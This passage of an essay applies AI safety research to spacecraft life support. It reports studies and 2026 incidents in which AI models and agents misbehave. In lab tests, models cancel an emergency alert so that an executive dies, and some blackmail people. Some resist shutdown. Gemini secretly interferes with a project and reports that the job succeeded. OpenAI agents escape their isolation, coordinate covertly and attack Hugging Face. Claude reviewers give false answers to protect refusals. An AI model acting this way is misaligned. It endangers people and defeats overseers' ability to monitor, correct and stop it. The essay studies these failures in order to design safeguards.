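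Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, a post on his software blog, gives the results for ten models, each with 100 runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cancelled the alert |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | Anthropic | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 65% |
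| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 0% |

The average is 59%, but it excludes some of the 16 models in the wider study. Anthropic left out any model that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time in a control version, where the model had no reason to want the executive dead. Confusion about the tool is therefore unlikely to explain the high rates. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert in 100 runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

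*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic itself called the scenario "extremely contrived". The researchers deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace would usually offer other options. They also warned that putting so many important details close together may have led the models to use all of them. At the time, they knew of no such case in real use.

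Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI "scheming" relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks proper control conditions, and describes models in language that assumes human-like intentions. They were criticising the whole field, including an earlier blackmail test by Anthropic. The emergency-alert test is less open to the first two criticisms than most, because it had a control version and 100 runs per model. But it cannot show how often an agent would face such a choice outside a laboratory.

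Another objection is that the researchers searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour. According to the forum discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, said they went through hundreds of prompts before Claude resorted to blackmail in a related scenario. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. But Lynch also said the same prompts then worked on every other leading model, so the weakness was not limited to Claude.

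Some critics think the models recognised an obviously staged story and acted as it seemed to require. They may be right, but a controller that could mistake a real emergency for fiction would still be dangerous. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, notes that models behaved better when they suspected a test, so the results could understate the problem. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests but calls for a way to measure how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action.

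Salib points out that the alert had to pass through the AI, a detail the researchers invented to make the scenario work. This may be the most useful detail for a spacecraft designer. If the server room's alarm had been wired directly to the emergency services, every model in the table would have scored zero.

### What changed in later models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the company's test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. This large improvement was in blackmail, not in the emergency alert scenario.

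*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the fuller technical account, shows why a perfect score should be interpreted carefully. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations much like the test. Its average rate of bad behaviour across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples of Claude advising people on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with far less data, although they did not resemble the test.

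Training a model on examples close to its test can improve its test results without making it behave well in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after such training, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those examples. A life-support controller trained on the faults in its own acceptance tests could have the same problem. Engineers should therefore keep some test scenarios from the people who train it.

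Kutasov and colleagues suspect that science fiction contributed to the original behaviour. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about AI characters from its training text. In one experiment, training on new stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced the bad behaviour. HAL may therefore have slightly influenced the real models that people compare with it, though nobody has measured the effect of any one film.

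Newer models still fail in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in charge of a fictional research project involving an ethically disputed experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. In one run it reported that the job had finished successfully, and admitted the change only when a manager asked specific questions. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, although they often stopped or changed the work openly.

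Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they caution against ranking the models. A model that never secretly interfered in 20 runs could also still have a true interference rate of 14% in that scenario. But the misleading status report is relevant to spacecraft because the agent that changed the work also reported on it. The log of a life-support agent's actions should come from the valves' position switches, not from the agent's summary.

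### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Evidence now comes from real use as well as laboratory tests. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that submitted a change to a public software project. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

A much larger case began inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in July 2026, when its agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

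METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, independently investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to find a way past a common hacking test. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

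This resembles the controller that cleans the air around its sensor. The agents were trying to succeed at a test, and the method they found harmed people who had nothing to do with it. We can explain their behavior without assuming malice or a wish to survive.

People also had time to intervene. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier and was as much a failure of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security. OpenAI missed some warning signs and did not act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its account also left gaps, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

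The incident shows that a well-funded developer can be wrong about whether its AI agents are isolated. These agents were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a commercial AI assistant might not behave the same way.

### From offices and computer networks to a spacecraft

Most of these percentages do not apply to life support. A small network that learned only to move four dampers has no concept of an executive or of its own replacement, and it cannot send email. It could still exploit a badly placed sensor. An AI agent that supervised the whole ship, read the crew's messages and wrote its own plans would be much more like the models in these tests.

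Engineers can limit a spacecraft's AI agent to a short list of commands, which would rule out most of what the OpenAI agents did. But the crew cannot leave, and Earth may take 50 minutes to respond. A company can still repair its systems if it discovers an agent's misconduct after two months, but a spacecraft crew may not have time to fix a sealed vent discovered after two hours.

*AI is not ready to fly solo in space* (Tremper, 2026) concludes that AI isn't yet intelligent enough to keep space travellers safe. That conclusion is about ability, which is improving quickly. A more capable controller would probably make fewer mistakes in diagnosing a faulty valve, but it would also be better at finding ways to raise its score on a badly chosen measure.

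### Can a second AI check the first?

One remedy is to have another AI model review each command, but this works only if the reviewer tends to be right when the controller is wrong, or at least wrong in a different way.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

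Suppose a controller and its reviewer both get 1,000 decisions wrong, each with three wrong options, and an alarm sounds whenever they disagree:

| Reviewer | Same wrong answer | Mistakes that the alarm exposes |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy with the same inputs and no randomness | 100% | 0 |
| A closely related model (two Llama models from Meta) | 97% | 30 |
| An average pair of models | 60% | 400 |
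| A model that picks among the wrong answers at random | 33% | 667 |

Running exact copies of a model protects against a hardware fault but not against an error in the model, because every copy has the same error, just as identical programs share a software defect. Language models often generate outputs with some randomness, so copies may occasionally give different answers, but this is weak protection.

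Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect, because it may still have a similar design. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

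Some mistakes that models share may come from faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and in six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But faulty questions explain only the most extreme cases, since most of the 160 questions had a single, correctly marked answer.

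High confidence does not solve the problem either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found cases where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confidently wrong in the same way. This is weaker evidence than Kim and colleagues' work because the comparison used only 46 questions and not every result was statistically significant. All of these experiments used exam-style questions, so the 60% rate can't be assumed to hold for cabin-air decisions.

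An AI that reviews another AI can also be biased. Lynch and colleagues asked models whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every case, it had refused on ethical grounds. When told that a truthful answer would help train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models answered falsely in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other makers. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74% to 3%.

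This favours a reviewer from a different maker more clearly than the exam results do, but the comparison was uneven because the AI under review was a Claude model and the researchers had picked cases that tend to sway Claude models. Another maker's models might be biased in other cases. A stricter definition of following instructions cut the Claude models' false answers to between 7% and 23%, although several of them then often declined to answer.

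On the Mars craft, an AI reviewer should therefore answer a narrow factual question, such as whether a command would reduce any berth's airflow below a stated minimum. It should have no information about what its answer will mean for the controller, and if it declines to answer, the crew should get a warning. Even then, two excellent models that both read the badly placed sensor would report that the cabin is fine, so adding a second sensor would help the crew more than adding a second model.

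### Safeguards and their costs

Designers can prevent much of this harm by limiting what an AI model can do and hide, even if they don't know what goal it is pursuing. Space Ambition expects most near-term missions to combine a trusted conventional controller, which guarantees basic safety, with an AI module that improves performance. The table applies that idea to the Mars craft.

| Safeguard | Example | Cost |
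|---|---|---|
| Separate authority for separate functions | The AI that schedules ventilation cannot silence alarms, edit the maintenance log or control the hatches | More computers, and more connections to test |
| Hardwired limits | A mechanical stop keeps each berth's damper partly open | Extra fan power, and less freedom in unusual situations |
| Independent sensors and alarms | A sensor in each berth sounds an alarm directly | Calibration, spare parts and false alarms |
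| A shutdown that leaves basic life support running | A hand switch disconnects the AI, and local controllers hold their last safe settings | Less efficient recycling, and regular practice for the crew |

Some of these drawbacks are easy to estimate. If the damper stop guarantees 12 cubic metres of air an hour, the berth will settle at about 3 mmHg when the cabin is at 2, whatever the AI commands. But the stop also prevents the AI from closing off a berth when there is smoke, so a fire alarm has to be able to stop the fans themselves. Four berth sensors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false reading every minute, would wake the crew with false alarms about 52 times in 900 days. Requiring two consecutive high readings would prevent many of those alarms but delay real ones by a minute.

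The shutdown switch needs to physically disconnect the AI from the valves. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were told to shut down while solving maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, in a few cases despite explicit orders to allow the shutdown. The reasons are disputed, but a physical switch works whichever explanation is right.

The crew must also be willing to use the off switch. If turning off the AI stopped the air supply, they would hesitate for good reason, as Bowman and Poole might have in *2001: A Space Odyssey* with a computer that ran their whole ship. If local controllers keep the air breathable, the main loss from a mistaken shutdown is the water that the Sabatier reactor would have recovered, about 57 kg for a crew of four over 30 days.

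### The case against splitting control

Dividing authority between controllers can create new dangers. Suppose smoke appears in the cabin and a fire controller stops the fans. A separate air controller then detects rising carbon dioxide and restarts them, which feeds the fire even though both controllers are working correctly. A single controller in charge of both functions could weigh one hazard against the other.

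Separate controllers can also fail to recognize that two problems have the same cause. If a cooling unit fails and the carbon dioxide remover loses its air, the remover's AI might repeatedly restart a healthy machine while the cooling system's AI works on the real fault. A single controller with all the readings could connect the two problems immediately. Separate controllers are also harder to test, because six of them form 15 pairs in which one controller might interfere with the other.

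The most serious objection to requiring several controllers to approve a command is the delay. If three controllers had to approve it in turn, and each made decisions every five minutes, approval could take 15 minutes. Air escaping through a 25 mm opening would bring the cabin down to 70 kPa in about six minutes, so checks that stop one AI from doing harm could also keep another from responding to a leak in time.

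These are good arguments against requiring agreement for every action, but they do not justify giving one AI all the authority. One program can read every sensor and propose a coordinated plan without being able to carry out all of it. For urgent hazards, designers can settle the conflicts in advance. On the Mars craft, a fixed rule could let the fire alarm keep the fans off for ten minutes. Carbon dioxide in a closed berth would rise by about 1 mmHg in that time, a small risk compared with a fire. The local controller would still close a valve to vacuum without waiting for approval.

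Splitting authority also fails if the parts can act as one. OpenAI's 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but hundreds cooperated through a channel their developers had not approved. On a spacecraft, six AI agents that are copies of one model and can freely exchange messages might provide little more protection than a single agent. Designers could restrict them to a few fixed messages, such as "berth 2 airflow low", and have a conventional program reject anything else. The agents would then be worse at solving unfamiliar problems together, so the crew would have to solve more of them.
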